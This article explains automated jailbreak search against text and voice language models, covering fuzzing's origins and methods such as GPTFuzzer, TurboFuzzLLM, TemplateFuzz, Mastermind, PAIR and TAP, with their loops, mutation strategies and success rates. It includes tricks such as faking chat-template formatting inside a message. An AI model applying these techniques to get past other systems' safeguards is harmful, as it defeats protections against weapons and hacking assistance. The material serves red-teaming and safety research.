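# Automated jailbreak search in text and audio: how feedback-guided mutation works and what its results show

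## Jailbreaks, red-teaming and fuzzing: the background

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a language model to produce content its safeguards are meant to block. Automated jailbreak search tests those safeguards by repeatedly altering a written or spoken request that the model should refuse. A program sends the request, reads the answer, and uses the answers so far to choose the next alteration. The method descends from fuzzing, a software-testing technique from the late 1980s, and several of its difficulties arise because language models differ from ordinary software.

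### Why models refuse, and why refusals fail

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. This gives the model its abilities, including some that the developer would rather not hand to everybody. A later stage, usually reinforcement learning from human feedback, shifts the model towards the answers that human raters prefer, and for some requests the raters prefer a refusal. The result is a tendency, not a rule. No line of code inside the model compares each answer with a list of banned subjects; the model picked up refusing from examples, much as it picked up grammar. (Companies often add separate filters that screen requests or answers. A tester then attacks the whole system and not only the model.)

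*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026), summarising earlier research, traces jailbreaks to two weaknesses in safety training. Suppose a developer has trained a toy model never to say the word "blue", so that it declines to name the colour of a clear sky. The first weakness is that safety training can conflict with the training to be useful. If a user asks for the colours of the French flag, the model has been trained both to give a complete list and to leave one colour out, and the wording of the request may determine which it does. The second is that safety training may not cover everything the model can do. If the model also reads Welsh but all the developer's examples of refusals were in English, it may not refuse the same question in Welsh.

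People first found such gaps by hand and shared them. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* cites a count of 131 jailbreak communities on platforms such as Reddit and Discord. In *GPTFUZZER*, Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023) give a small demonstration of why anyone would want to automate this work. They took a jailbreak template (a reusable text into which an attacker inserts a request) that worked on an older version of ChatGPT but failed on its update. When they added some text at the beginning, the template worked on both versions, so the update had blocked the original wording but not a close variant.

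That is a single example from an obsolete model, but the problem persists in current ones. For its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI tested current systems on weapons capable of mass harm and on hacking, the areas where developers have put the most effort into safeguards. Its "minimal standard" requires only reasonable, state-of-the-art protection against a designated set of readily accessible jailbreaks. Multiple frontier models did not meet it in August 2026.

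### Red-teaming and kinds of access

*Red-teaming* means attacking a system on behalf of its defenders to find its failures. FAR.AI publishes its findings so that outsiders can see the current state of safeguards and developers have a goal to work towards. *GPT-Red* (2026) uses the failures it finds directly in training. An attacker model, which is a language model that writes the attacks, earns reward for steering a conversation towards disallowed help, while the defending model earns reward for refusing or giving a safe answer.

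Skilled people can write jailbreaks without a search program. Yu and colleagues object that doing so takes expertise and time, that nobody can repeat the work for every new version of every model, and that people overlook things. They were introducing an automated tool, which gave them a reason to stress these points. The first two points seem hard to dispute, but the claim that people miss more than a program does needs to be tested by experiment.

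An attacker's options depend heavily on how much of the system the attacker can see. With *black-box* access, the attacker sees only the outputs of the target (the model or system under attack), as any customer of a hosted chatbot does. With *white-box* access, the attacker also sees the model's weights, the numbers set by training, and can use them to compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would shift the output. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access to it. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards institute NIST (2025) defines white-box attacks as those that assume full knowledge of the system, and associates black-box attacks with the ability to submit queries and receive predictions. Some black-box attackers can learn more from each query than others, because predictions may be bare labels or may include the model's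 confidence, though a chatbot typically returns only text.

### Fuzzing

In the autumn of 1988, Barton Miller, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, was working from home over a dial-up line during a thunderstorm. Noise on the line kept inserting garbage characters into his commands, as was normal at the time. *Introduction to Fuzz Testing* (2025), a textbook chapter Miller co-wrote, recounts his surprise that these characters crashed standard programs such as text editors. He assigned the problem to his graduate class as a project.

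*An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* (Miller, Fredriksen and So, 1989), which appeared in a journal in December 1990, describes how students wrote a program called fuzz to produce streams of up to 100,000 random characters. They fed its output to 88 utility programs on seven versions of the UNIX operating system. On each version they tested in full, roughly a quarter to a third of the programs crashed or hung. The original method still found failures when Miller and two colleagues ran it again for a 2020 study. According to dyninst's *The Relevance of Classic Fuzz Testing*, the study's code repository, 9 of 74 utilities failed on Linux, 15 of 78 on FreeBSD and 12 of 76 on MacOS.

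Every test needs a way to decide whether the program passed, which testers call the *oracle*. Miller's oracle was deliberately crude. A program failed if it crashed or hung and passed otherwise, regardless of its output. According to *Fuzz Testing of Application Reliability*, the project's home page at UW-Madison, this simplicity and the random input made the method easy to automate and the results easy to compare across systems.

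Many programs check the format of their input before doing anything else, and random characters rarely pass the check. Later fuzzers therefore start from an existing input, often a valid one, and make random changes to it, called *mutations*. But Zalewski writes in the documentation for his fuzzer, *american fuzzy lop*, that blind random mutations are very unlikely to reach certain parts of a program's code.

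American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), which Michal Zalewski formally announced in *(kind of) new tool* (2014), adds a way to detect progress. AFL inserts small markers into the program under test that record which piece of code runs after which. When a mutated file triggers a step from one piece of code to another that no earlier file had triggered, AFL keeps that file to mutate further, even if the program hasn't crashed.

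Zalewski's *Pulling JPEGs out of thin air* (2014) shows how much this feedback helps. He ran AFL on a program that reads JPEG images, starting from a text file containing only the word "hello". The program rejected the file. AFL tried many changes, and one change to the first byte produced the same error, that the file was not a JPEG, but by a slightly different route through the code. AFL kept that version. A change to its second byte then opened another route, and the process continued for several hundred million runs. After about six hours on an eight-core machine, AFL had built a valid image that was blank, grey and three pixels wide. Blind mutation would have had essentially no chance of doing this, because dozens of changes would all have had to be right at once.

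Yu and colleagues break fuzzing of this general kind into four steps:

1. The tester supplies one or more *seeds*, the inputs from which the search starts. They form a pool.
2. The fuzzer selects an input from the pool, either at random or by some rule that favours promising ones.
3. It mutates that input to make a new one.
4. It executes the program on the new input. If the program crashes or takes a path not seen before, the new input joins the pool, and the fuzzer goes back to selecting.

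Their own tool, GPTFuzzer, applies the same steps to a language model, with human-written jailbreak templates as the seeds.

### What changes when the target is a language model

A jailbroken model produces a fluent answer and stops normally, without crashing, so the oracle of 1990 would count the run as a pass. Software testers face a milder form of this problem when a program returns a wrong result without crashing. Zalewski suggests making a program abort whenever two arithmetic libraries give different results for the same input, so that the fuzzer can detect the error as a crash. This works because a program can check exactly whether two results differ, but there is no equally exact test for whether an answer is harmful.

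A jailbreak search needs a *judge*, which is a model, a rule or a person that decides whether an answer counts as a success. For the toy model, a rule that looks for the word "blue" would count "I am not allowed to say blue" as a successful jailbreak and would miss "the colour of a sapphire", which reveals the answer. The judge in *GPT-Red* is a rubric that measures how close an answer comes to a maximally harmful one. A separate filter removes attacks that already contain the disallowed content and only request a translation or some other surface change, since the answer would tell the user nothing new. Asking the toy model to repeat the word "blue" would be an attack of this kind. Other researchers give ambiguous answers to human reviewers. The judge's errors can affect the search as well as the final count. If the search keeps the inputs that the judge approves and mutates those, it will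 move towards inputs that the judge wrongly approves.

Jailbreak search also lacks AFL's record of the route each input takes through the code. A language model performs nearly the same arithmetic whatever the words are, so this record would look much the same for a refusal and a jailbreak, and a black-box tester couldn't obtain it anyway. The tester is like someone trying to build the JPEG from the error messages alone. The toy model might give the same refusal to a hundred rewordings, and those refusals might not show that one of the rewordings was a single word away from working.

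AFL gets stuck when a program gives no sign that an input is closer to passing a check. Zalewski's example is a program that compares part of the input with a long password in a single step, so a nearly correct guess gets the same result as a completely wrong one. A jailbreak search can get stuck in the same way if a model's refusals reveal as little, because feedback can guide the search only when the responses to failed attempts differ in some informative way.

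Language models can also answer the same input differently on different occasions. Ordinary programs can be erratic too, but fuzzing has mostly been able to rely on the same input producing the same result. Miller's fuzz program could reproduce a random stream so that a tester could rerun a failure. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of one). Shen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) explain in *TEMPLATEFUZZ* that the system may always take the most probable token, which makes the output deterministic in principle, or draw one at random according to the probabilities. With random draws, a single attempt is weak evidence about an input. If a rewording makes the toy model say "blue" one time in ten, a search that tries it once will discard it nine times out of ten. Trying it 25 times raises the probability of at least one success to 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about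 93%, but uses 25 queries on one candidate. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), who attack voice systems in *'From Prompt to Perturbation'*, run every candidate 25 times and average the results.

### Two kinds of voice system

Speech adds another complication, because systems that sound alike to a caller can work quite differently inside. Suppose someone whispers "What colour is a clear sky?" to a voice version of the toy model while a radio plays in the background.

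In a *cascaded* voice system, a speech-recognition program turns the recording into text, a language model writes an answer, and a speech synthesiser reads it aloud. If the transcription is correct, the language model receives only those six words, without the whisper, the radio, or the speaker's accent, pace, hesitation and apparent mood. Huang and colleagues list this loss of *paralinguistic* information (what speech conveys beyond its words) among the drawbacks of cascaded systems, together with delay and the passing on of errors. Background noise and the speaker's delivery can affect the answer only by causing transcription errors. For example, if the radio causes the recogniser to write "ski" for "sky", the language model gets a question about a ski.

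An *end-to-end* audio model has no separate transcription step. It converts the sound into an internal representation and works on that, so its input can include a whispered tone or a radio in the background as well as the words. If someone whispers a question and then shouts it, the language model in a cascaded system receives the same text both times, provided the recogniser transcribes both recordings correctly. An end-to-end model receives two different inputs, and safety training that covered one may not have covered the other.

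According to Huang and colleagues, cascaded systems are exposed mainly to text jailbreaks read aloud by a person or program. End-to-end models are also exposed to *perturbations*, which are changes to the sound of a request, such as added noise or altered speed. A perturbation can affect a cascaded system only by altering the transcript. An outside tester may not know which design a product uses, and Huang and colleagues assume that their attacker does not.

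Anyone who wants to use automated search on these systems, in text or in speech, faces three questions. How does the search work, given that a refusal may reveal very little about how close an attempt came to succeeding? Does it work better than random sampling, gradient-based attacks and human red-teamers? And what do its results show about a system's safety, both when it finds jailbreaks and when it finds none?

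## The search loop: select, mutate, query, judge, keep

An automated jailbreak search keeps a pool of candidate attacks and repeats a short cycle until it succeeds or exhausts its *query budget*, the number of times it may question the target. In GPTFuzzer, the 2023 tool introduced above, the candidates are jailbreak templates, and each round has five steps:

1. Select a template from the pool.
2. Mutate it. An attacker model rewrites the template into a new one.
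3. Query the target: insert a forbidden request into the new template and send the result.
4. Judge whether the answer is a jailbreak.
5. Keep the new template in the pool if it worked, and discard it otherwise.

The keep step is stricter in GPTFuzzer than in AFL, which also keeps inputs that show only partial progress. GPTFuzzer has no measure of partial progress on a single request, so it discards a template that fails, even if it nearly succeeded.

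### One round of GPTFuzzer

The pool starts with 77 jailbreak templates that people had written and shared online. Yu and colleagues used only templates with a slot that accepts any question. When a template needed several turns of conversation, they rewrote it as a single message so that each attempt would use one query.

Random changes to characters, which work well enough on image files, would turn these texts into gibberish. GPTFuzzer has ChatGPT rewrite them instead. Because ChatGPT's output varies, the same instruction applied to the same template gives a different text each time. There are five such instructions. Suppose a template for the toy model, which must not say "blue", wraps the question in a short story set in a paint shop:

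| Mutation | What it changes | Effect on the paint-shop template |
|---|---|---|
| Generate | Keeps the style but replaces the content | A similar story, now set in a flag factory |
| Crossover | Merges two templates | The paint shop combined with a quiz from another template |
| Expand | Adds sentences at the beginning | An introduction to the shopkeeper, then the old story |
| Shorten | Condenses long sentences | The same story in fewer words |
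| Rephrase | Keeps the meaning but changes the wording | The same story told in other words |

(Expand adds text only at the beginning because language models often failed when told to insert it in the middle.)

The judge is a small language model, RoBERTa, that Yu and colleagues trained to classify answers. They first put each of 100 questions into all 77 templates, sent the resulting prompts to ChatGPT and labelled the 7,700 answers by hand. An answer counts as a jailbreak if it contains the forbidden content, even with a warning attached. If the toy model plays the shopkeeper but declines to name the colour, the answer still counts as a refusal. The judge makes some mistakes, but it classified 1,540 answers in 37 seconds. GPT-4 took almost an hour and a half, which is too slow for a loop that needs a verdict on every query.

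The loop can run against one question or many. With one question, it stops at the first success. With 100 questions, it sends each new template to the target once per question. The template's *reward* is the share of questions on which it works, and the template joins the pool if it works on at least one.

In a one-question run, as Yu and colleagues describe it, every reward is zero until the success that ends the run. The pool therefore never grows, and the program gets no evidence about which template is more promising. It tests single rewrites of human templates until one works. Successes accumulate and steer later choices only in the many-question runs.

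### Choosing which template to mutate

Some templates work far better than others, so picking at random wastes queries. Always picking the current best has the opposite fault, since a better template may be sitting in the pool almost untried. A standard compromise, called UCB (for "upper confidence bound"), gives each template a score and selects the highest:

score = average reward + c·√(2 ln N/(n + 1))

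N is the number of rounds so far, n is the number of times the search has selected this template, and c is a constant that sets the weight of the second term, which is a bonus for templates with few tries.

With N = 100 and c = 0.5, a template with an average reward of 0.4 after 30 tries gets a bonus of 0.5·√(9.21/31), or about 0.27, and scores about 0.67. Another template with an average of only 0.2 after 3 tries gets a bonus of 0.5·√(9.21/4), or about 0.76, and scores about 0.96, so the search selects it. If its average stays at 0.2, its score falls to about 0.66 after seven more tries, and the search goes back to the first template.

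The rule can still concentrate the search on one family of templates. Yu and colleagues point out that it may keep favouring a template that succeeds early over others. The formula also counts tries for each template separately and ignores which template a mutant came from. A mutant that has just joined the pool has n = 0, so in the example above it would score about 1.52 before earning any reward, and the search would select it next. If its own mutants succeed, they join the pool with the same large bonus, and the search can use most of its queries on close relatives of one lucky template.

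MCTS-Explore (MCTS stands for Monte Carlo tree search), the selection method that Yu and colleagues designed for GPTFuzzer, deals with this by arranging the pool as a family tree. The original seeds branch from a common root, and each mutant branches from the template that produced it. To select a template, the program starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the highest-scoring child until it reaches the end of a branch. The score uses the same formula, except that N now counts visits to the parent. A visit to any template also counts as a visit to all its ancestors, so the bonus shrinks for a whole family that has been tried many times.

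An ordinary tree search of this kind would mutate only the templates at the ends of branches. MCTS-Explore adds a fixed probability of stopping at each step on the way down, which gives older templates another chance. It also discounts success in long lines of descent. If a mutant earns a reward, the program credits the templates on the path with

max(reward − α × path length, β)

where α is the penalty per step and β is a small minimum. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.05, for instance, a reward of 0.6 counts as 0.4 on a path of length two and as 0.1 on a path of length five. The minimum ensures that a success never counts as zero or less.

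### What GPTFuzzer found in 2023

GPTFuzzer's targets are long obsolete, so its success rates are only of historical interest, but its comparisons between versions of the loop are still useful. The three main targets were ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and two small open-weight models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B-Chat. Search was hardly necessary against ChatGPT and Vicuna, because the best human-written template already worked on 99 of the 100 questions for each. Llama-2 was much harder to jailbreak. The best template worked on only 20 questions, 47 of the 77 templates worked on none, and no template worked on 46 of the questions.

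Yu and colleagues therefore concentrated on Llama-2. They gave the search up to 500 queries for each of the 46 resistant questions. In a separate run, they gave it 50,000 queries for all 100 questions together, enough to test 500 new templates. They repeated both runs with different seeds. In the last column, a question counts as a success if any of the five best templates works on it.

| Seeds | Resistant questions broken, of 46 | Average queries | Best template, 100 questions | Best five templates |
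|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 | 43 | 178 | 60% | 87% |
| Those that had worked at least once | 45 | 106 | 47% | 90% |
| The five most successful | 46 | 22 | 57% | 96% |
| Only those that had never worked | 21 | 359 | 53% | 93% |

In the last row, templates that had failed on every question still led to 21 successes in the one-question runs, where the search makes only one rewrite at a time. Yu and colleagues suggest that Llama-2's developers may have trained it against some of these templates specifically. If so, the training blocked those particular texts but not close variants of them, as in the ChatGPT example from the previous section.

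The many-question figures need more caution. The best template from seeds that had never worked had a 53% success rate, compared with 47% for the best template from seeds that had worked. This is hard to explain except by chance, so differences of a few points probably mean little. The search also chose its best templates using the same 100 questions used to measure their success rate, which inflates that rate.

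Starting from all 77 seeds, the best template reached 29% when the program took templates in turn, 37% with random selection, 55% with UCB and 60% with MCTS-Explore. Using rewards to select made a large difference, while the tree in MCTS-Explore added only five points to UCB. Random selection still used feedback, because the pool kept only successes. Combining mutations also helped. All five together reached 60%, compared with 47% for crossover, the best single mutation, and 23% for shorten, the worst.

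Yu and colleagues also tested whether the templates work on new questions and other models. They ran the program against all three models at once, with 80,000 queries, and kept a template only if it worked at least once on each. They then tried the five best templates on 100 new questions and nine additional models, counting a question as a success if at least one of the five worked. The success rate was 100% for ChatGPT, over 90% for Claude 2, about 80% for the largest Llama-2 and over 60% for GPT-4. The templates did better than the best human-written ones, and better than rewrites of a human template made without feedback. The comparison with the rewrites is weaker evidence for feedback than it seems, because the rewrites were only five attempts, made without any search.

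GPTFuzzer never changes the question inside the template, so a filter that looks for forbidden keywords could still catch the prompt. Yu and colleagues also concede that its templates tend to resemble the human-written originals, and that sending so many queries could get an attacker blocked.

### Parts that many attacks share

All or part of this loop appears in attacks that otherwise look unrelated. *EasyJailbreak* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents a toolkit that assembles attacks from four interchangeable parts. A *selector* chooses candidates, a *mutator* changes them, a *constraint* removes those that are bound to fail, and an *evaluator* judges the answers.

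GPTFuzzer has every part except a constraint. TAP, in which a language model revises its own attempts, has a constraint that deletes off-topic revisions. GCG, a white-box attack, selects and mutates using the target's internal calculations. Other attacks are much simpler. One only translates the request into another language and judges the answer. It has a mutator and an evaluator but no selector, so it makes a single pass and doesn't use refusals to guide further attempts.

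Sharing parts makes it easier to compare attacks under the same conditions, but the results can differ a lot from the original reports. When Zhou and colleagues ran GPTFuzzer, it succeeded on 35% of requests against GPT-3.5 and on none against GPT-4. They used different questions and a different judge, and their version of GPTFuzzer lists somewhat different mutations, including translation. Any of these could account for part of the difference from the original results, because a success rate depends on the whole setup as well as the algorithm.

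### Saving queries: TurboFuzzLLM

*TURBOFUZZLLM* (Goel, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes two problems a team at Amazon Web Services had when it tried to use GPTFuzzer in practice. New templates often succeeded on the same easy questions as earlier ones, and the program sent every template with every question, even when the template was plainly useless.

TurboFuzzLLM changes several steps of the loop. It adds five mutations, the most inventive of which shows the attacker model a template before and after a successful series of changes and has it apply the same changes to another template. It also keeps a running score for each mutation within each family of templates, so it can learn that shortening, for example, works well on one family and badly on another. To save queries, it abandons a new template that keeps failing. With 200 questions, it stops after 20 failed attempts in a row.

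On 200 harmful requests with a budget of 4,000 queries, TurboFuzzLLM broke 98% against GPT-4o and GPTFuzzer broke 28%. The targets date from 2023 and 2024, so these rates are also out of date. The gap arises because the budget covers few templates. A program that sends each template with up to 200 requests can test only 20 to 28 templates before the queries run out. (The number can exceed 20 because both programs dropped a request once they had broken it.) With five times the budget, GPTFuzzer's rate rose to 69%.

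Goel and colleagues also removed their improvements one at a time. The success rate against GPT-4o fell to 54% without the new mutations, 76% without the new selection rules, and 31% without early exit, which is barely above GPTFuzzer. Removing both early exit and a warm-up stage that tries the original templates unchanged gave 42%, higher than removing early exit alone, probably because warm-up without early exit uses much of the query budget on templates that don't work.

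The templates that the loop keeps can also be used as training data. Goel and colleagues trained the open-weight model Gemma 7B to give safe answers to 1,171 successful attacks. A new search then succeeded on 26% of the requests, down from 100% before the training. The training attacks used the same requests as the test, so this drop may overstate the protection against new requests.

### Changing what the search mutates

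TemplateFuzz, a 2026 system by Shen and colleagues, mutates the *chat template* and leaves the wording of the request unchanged. A chat template, which is different from a jailbreak template, is the formatting that software wraps around a conversation before the model reads it: standing instructions, earlier messages, speaker labels, separators between messages, and a cue for the model to begin its answer. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can edit all of this.

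Careless edits to the chat template can make the model useless. If the toy model can no longer detect where the question ends and repeats one phrase forever, it no longer refuses, but its output doesn't help an attacker. TemplateFuzz therefore tests each new template with both harmful requests and ordinary general-knowledge questions, and its scores reward both jailbreaks and correct answers. It uses a modified MCTS-Explore that adds a mutant to the tree only if its success rate is above average and it does little harm to accuracy. It also periodically prunes branches that have stopped improving.

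Shen and colleagues ran TemplateFuzz, GPTFuzzer and TurboFuzzLLM for 100 rounds each against twelve open-weight models, with 520 harmful requests per round. TemplateFuzz's best five templates succeeded on 98% of requests on average, with an average accuracy loss of about one percentage point. GPTFuzzer reached about 89% and TurboFuzzLLM about 84%. In a second test on Llama-2-7B, with at most 50 queries for each of 50 requests, TemplateFuzz succeeded on 45 requests, TurboFuzzLLM on 20 and GPTFuzzer on 8. TurboFuzzLLM's improvements over GPTFuzzer seem to help mainly when queries are scarce.

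TemplateFuzz's advantage comes partly from its guided search, but a large part comes from attacking the chat template, which TurboFuzzLLM and GPTFuzzer don't do. On Llama-2-7B, its best template reached a 96% success rate. When Shen and colleagues replaced its selection rules with random choice, the rate was 74%, still well above TurboFuzzLLM's 59% and GPTFuzzer's 42% on the same model. Customers of hosted models usually can't edit the chat template, so Shen and colleagues tried imitating one inside an ordinary message. They report success rates of 80% to 100% on five commercial models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

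Mastermind moves the search further from the wording by making each candidate a combination of general strategies. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Driven Multi-Turn Jailbreaking on Large Language Models*, designed it for conversations of up to ten turns, where the effect of changing one word depends on everything the target says afterwards. The program first runs attacks on an open-weight model. An attacker model then summarises each successful conversation as a few reusable strategies, which the program stores.

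Suppose the store for the toy model holds five strategies: chat about paintings, ask for a list, ask for a comparison, propose a quiz, and ask for a rhyme. The program writes a combination as a row of ones and zeros, so 11000 means paintings and a list, and 00110 means a comparison and a quiz. Each round then goes as follows:

1. The program selects combinations that have scored well. At the start, it takes ones that worked on similar requests.
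2. Crossover builds a new combination by taking each digit from one parent or the other at random. The two rows above might produce 10010, paintings and a quiz.
3. Mutation occasionally flips a digit. If it flips the last one, the result is 10011, which adds the rhyme.
4. One attacker model turns the combination into a plan, another writes the messages, and a third checks the answers and has failed messages rewritten.
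5. A judge scores every answer from 1 to 10, and the highest score in the conversation becomes the score of the combination.

The graded score can rank a conversation that partly succeeded above one that got only refusals. GPTFuzzer can't make that distinction because it gives a yes-or-no verdict on a single question.

Mastermind succeeded on an average of 87% of 200 harmful requests across fifteen models, compared with 70% for the best of four other multi-turn attacks. Against GPT-5, the hardest target, the figures were 60% and 44%. Li and colleagues then added Mastermind's parts one at a time and tested each version against GPT-5 on a sample of 50 requests. The model that writes the messages succeeded on 30% of them alone, 46% with a planner, 56% when the checking model was added, and 66% when the stored strategies were added too.

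The last ten points amount to five requests, and in another of the paper's tests the system reached about 36% without stored strategies, so the value of the store is uncertain. It is even harder to tell how much the loop's selection, crossover and mutation contributed, because Li and colleagues did not run a version that had the stored strategies but picked combinations at random.

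## Feedback: what the target's answer tells the search

A search is *guided* if the target's earlier answers change which candidate it is likely to try next, and *blind* if they do not. Write x₁ … xₜ for the candidates so far, and s₁ … sₜ for the signals that the search took from the answers, such as verdicts or scores. The search draws its next candidate from a distribution

q(xₜ₊₁ | x₁ … xₜ, s₁ … sₜ)

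The search is guided if q depends on the signals and blind otherwise. A blind search may still keep track of the candidates, for example to avoid trying one twice.

Best-of-N, which tries up to N randomly altered versions of a request and counts a success if any one works, is blind by this definition. The verdict on each version determines when the program stops but does not affect what it tries next. Feng, Liang and colleagues (2026) use one form of Best-of-N in *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, varying the accent, emotion and speaking rate of a spoken request. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025) make the same distinction in *Bits Leaked per Query*, where they class an attack that paraphrases a request until a paraphrase works as non-adaptive.

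A search that attacks a single request, gets only a yes or no from each attempt, and stops at the first yes is blind under this definition, however elaborate its selection rule. Every answer it receives before it stops is a no, so its designer could have listed all the candidates in advance, and a program trying them in order would do exactly as well. GPTFuzzer's one-question runs are an example. A yes-or-no verdict can guide a search only if the search continues after a success, as in GPTFuzzer's many-question runs.

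### Four signals

Suppose a search has made five failed attempts on the toy model, which must not say "blue". The last column gives the probability that the answer would have begun with "blue".

| Attempt | Verdict | Score out of 10 | Answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the colour of a clear sky | No | 1 | "I can't discuss that colour." | 0.001% |
| Ask it as a quiz question | No | 1 | "I can't discuss that colour." | 0.5% |
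| Have a painter in a story name it | No | 1 | "I can't discuss that colour, even in a story." | 0.01% |
| Ask in Welsh | No | 2 | "Please ask in English." | 0.2% |
| Ask for the colours of the French flag | No | 5 | "White, red and one more." | 4% |

The verdicts give no reason to prefer one attempt over another. The flag question can be distinguished by its score, but the first three attempts all score the same, and the scores don't explain any of the results.

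The wording of the target's answers gives more information than the score. It shows that the story did not disguise the request, that the Welsh question failed for a reason unrelated to colour, and that a list got a partial answer. A judge works out the score from the answer, so the score can't contain anything about the target that the answer lacks. The score's only advantage is that a simple program can use it more easily. A search needs something that can read to use the wording, so the methods below rely on an attacker model.

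The first two attempts got identical refusals, but token probabilities show that the quiz question was 500 times more likely than the direct question to produce "blue". If the target always picks the most probable word, this difference doesn't appear in the text until "blue" becomes the most probable. Token probabilities therefore provide the record of partial progress that AFL has and most jailbreak searches lack, but few attackers can see them.

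The first two signals can carry only a limited amount of information. A reply that can take one of *l* values carries at most log₂ *l* bits, as *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) notes in analysing a different kind of attack, so a verdict carries at most 1 bit and a ten-point score at most about 3.3 bits. Real verdicts carry far less. If one candidate in a hundred works, the answer is nearly always no, and a verdict carries about 0.08 bits on average.

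Kaneko and Baldwin propose that the number of queries an attack needs is about

log₂(1/ε) / I

where ε is the chance of failure that the attacker will accept and I is the information, in bits, that each reply carries about success. With ε at 1%, an attacker who gets half a bit per reply needs about 13 queries, and one who gets a twentieth of a bit needs about 133. The printed proof that no attack can do better looks wrong for yes-or-no outcomes. It starts from Fano's inequality, which in that case never requires more than one bit in total, however small ε is. The formula may still be roughly right, but the support for it comes from the measurements.

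Kaneko and Baldwin attacked seven models from 2024 and 2025, trying to jailbreak them, extract their hidden instructions and recover text the models had been made to forget. Attacks took about a thousand queries to succeed when the attacker saw only the answer text, about a hundred with token probabilities, and a few dozen when the model's reasoning was visible. For guided attacks, halving the information available to the attacker roughly doubled the queries needed. Blind paraphrasing showed no such relation because it didn't use the extra signals.

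### PAIR: an attacker model reads the answer

PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) was an early method for using the wording. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, describe a loop of four steps:

1. The attacker model receives the forbidden request, some general instructions and a record of the attempts so far. It writes a short assessment of what to improve, and then a new candidate.
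2. The program sends the candidate to the target, which sees none of the earlier attempts.
3. A judge decides whether the answer is a jailbreak.
4. If it isn't, the program adds the candidate, the answer and the verdict to the record and returns to step 1.

The flag question got two of the three colours from the toy model, so the attacker model might next write a prompt requesting the colours of the rainbow in order.

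Chao and colleagues call one such chain of attempts a stream. By default, PAIR runs 30 streams of up to three attempts each, so it uses at most 90 queries per request. In the 2024 revision of the paper, it succeeded on 88 of 100 requests against Vicuna, averaging 10 queries per success, and on 48 against GPT-4, averaging about 24. It succeeded on only 4 against Llama-2 and none against Claude 2. All these models are obsolete, and their reported rates varied between studies. When Zhou and colleagues ran PAIR in their toolkit, its success rate was 20% on GPT-4 and 27% on Llama-2-7B.

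It is hard to tell how much of PAIR's success comes from feedback. The attacker model writes the first candidate in each stream before it has any answer to read. When Chao and colleagues let streams run for up to 12 attempts, success was most likely on the first or second, and later attempts added progressively less. Beyond 50 attempts, results got worse because the attacker model got stuck in a loop. The drop after the first few attempts is partly a selection effect, as easy requests succeed early and leave the hard ones for later. Even so, Chao and colleagues chose many short streams over a few long ones, which suggests that a fresh start often helped more than another revision.

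The attacker model's instructions also mattered. Removing the example attacks from them cut success against Vicuna from 93% to 76%. Removing the written assessment cut it to 87%, but that drop may be noise, because PAIR's default version scored 93% in this test and 88% elsewhere in the paper. Chao and colleagues' ablations (tests that remove one part of a system at a time) don't include the most direct test of feedback, which would be to hide the target's answers from the attacker model and change nothing else.

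### TAP: branching and pruning

PAIR gives a promising stream no more queries than a hopeless one. TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), which Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, built on PAIR, shifts its effort towards the better candidates. Each round has four steps:

1. *Branch.* For each candidate it has kept, the attacker model writes four different revisions.
2. *Prune off-topic revisions.* An evaluator model deletes those that no longer ask for the same thing. "What colour is grass?" would get a friendly answer from the toy model and be of no use. Deleting it at this point saves a query.
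3. *Query and judge.* The program sends the remaining revisions to the target, and the evaluator scores each answer from 1 to 10. A score of 10 ends the search.
4. *Prune by score.* The program keeps the ten candidates with the highest scores and deletes the rest.

*Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) puts step 1 in formal notation. The attacker model revises a candidate p using the candidate's score r(p) and h(p), the history of its own branch. The wording of the target's answers therefore guides the revisions within a branch, and the scores determine which branches survive.

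Mehrotra and colleagues compared the two methods on 50 requests, with up to ten rounds for TAP. These results, too, are now history:

| Target | PAIR success | PAIR average queries | TAP success | TAP average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60% | 40 | 90% | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 78% | 40 | 94% | 16 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 24% | 55 | 60% | 116 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 60 | 4% | 66 |

They then tested TAP with parts removed, using GPT-4 Turbo as the target. The full method succeeded on 84% of requests with about 23 queries. With one revision per candidate instead of four, it succeeded on 48% with 33 queries. Without the off-topic filter, it succeeded on 72% with 55 queries, probably because off-topic candidates took some of the ten places from useful ones.

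In another test, they replaced the ten-point score with a yes-or-no score, and the success rate went from 84% to 86%, a difference of one request. With a yes-or-no score, all failed candidates tie, and TAP breaks ties arbitrarily, so step 4 kept ten candidates more or less at random. Ranking the failures by score apparently contributed very little. TAP's advantage over PAIR seems to come from writing several revisions of each candidate and filtering out the useless ones.

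A wrong verdict harms the search more than an uninformative one. When Mehrotra and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the evaluator, it labeled failed attempts as successes, so the search stopped after four or five queries and the true success rate fell to 4%.

### PAIR and TAP on newer models

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRT*, ran 37 attacks under a common set-up, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the attacker model. They included PAIR and a tree search called TreeAttack, which appears to be TAP. On five of the models from 2025, the success rates were:

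| Target | PAIR | TreeAttack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 38.5% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72.5% | 23.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 74.5% | 49.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 80% | 81% |

A method from 2023 still worked on most requests against several models two years newer, though not against GPT-5.2 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Later methods that also use feedback did much better. EvoSynth, which evolves attacks as code, reached 99% on GPT-5.2 and 74% on Claude Haiku 4.5.

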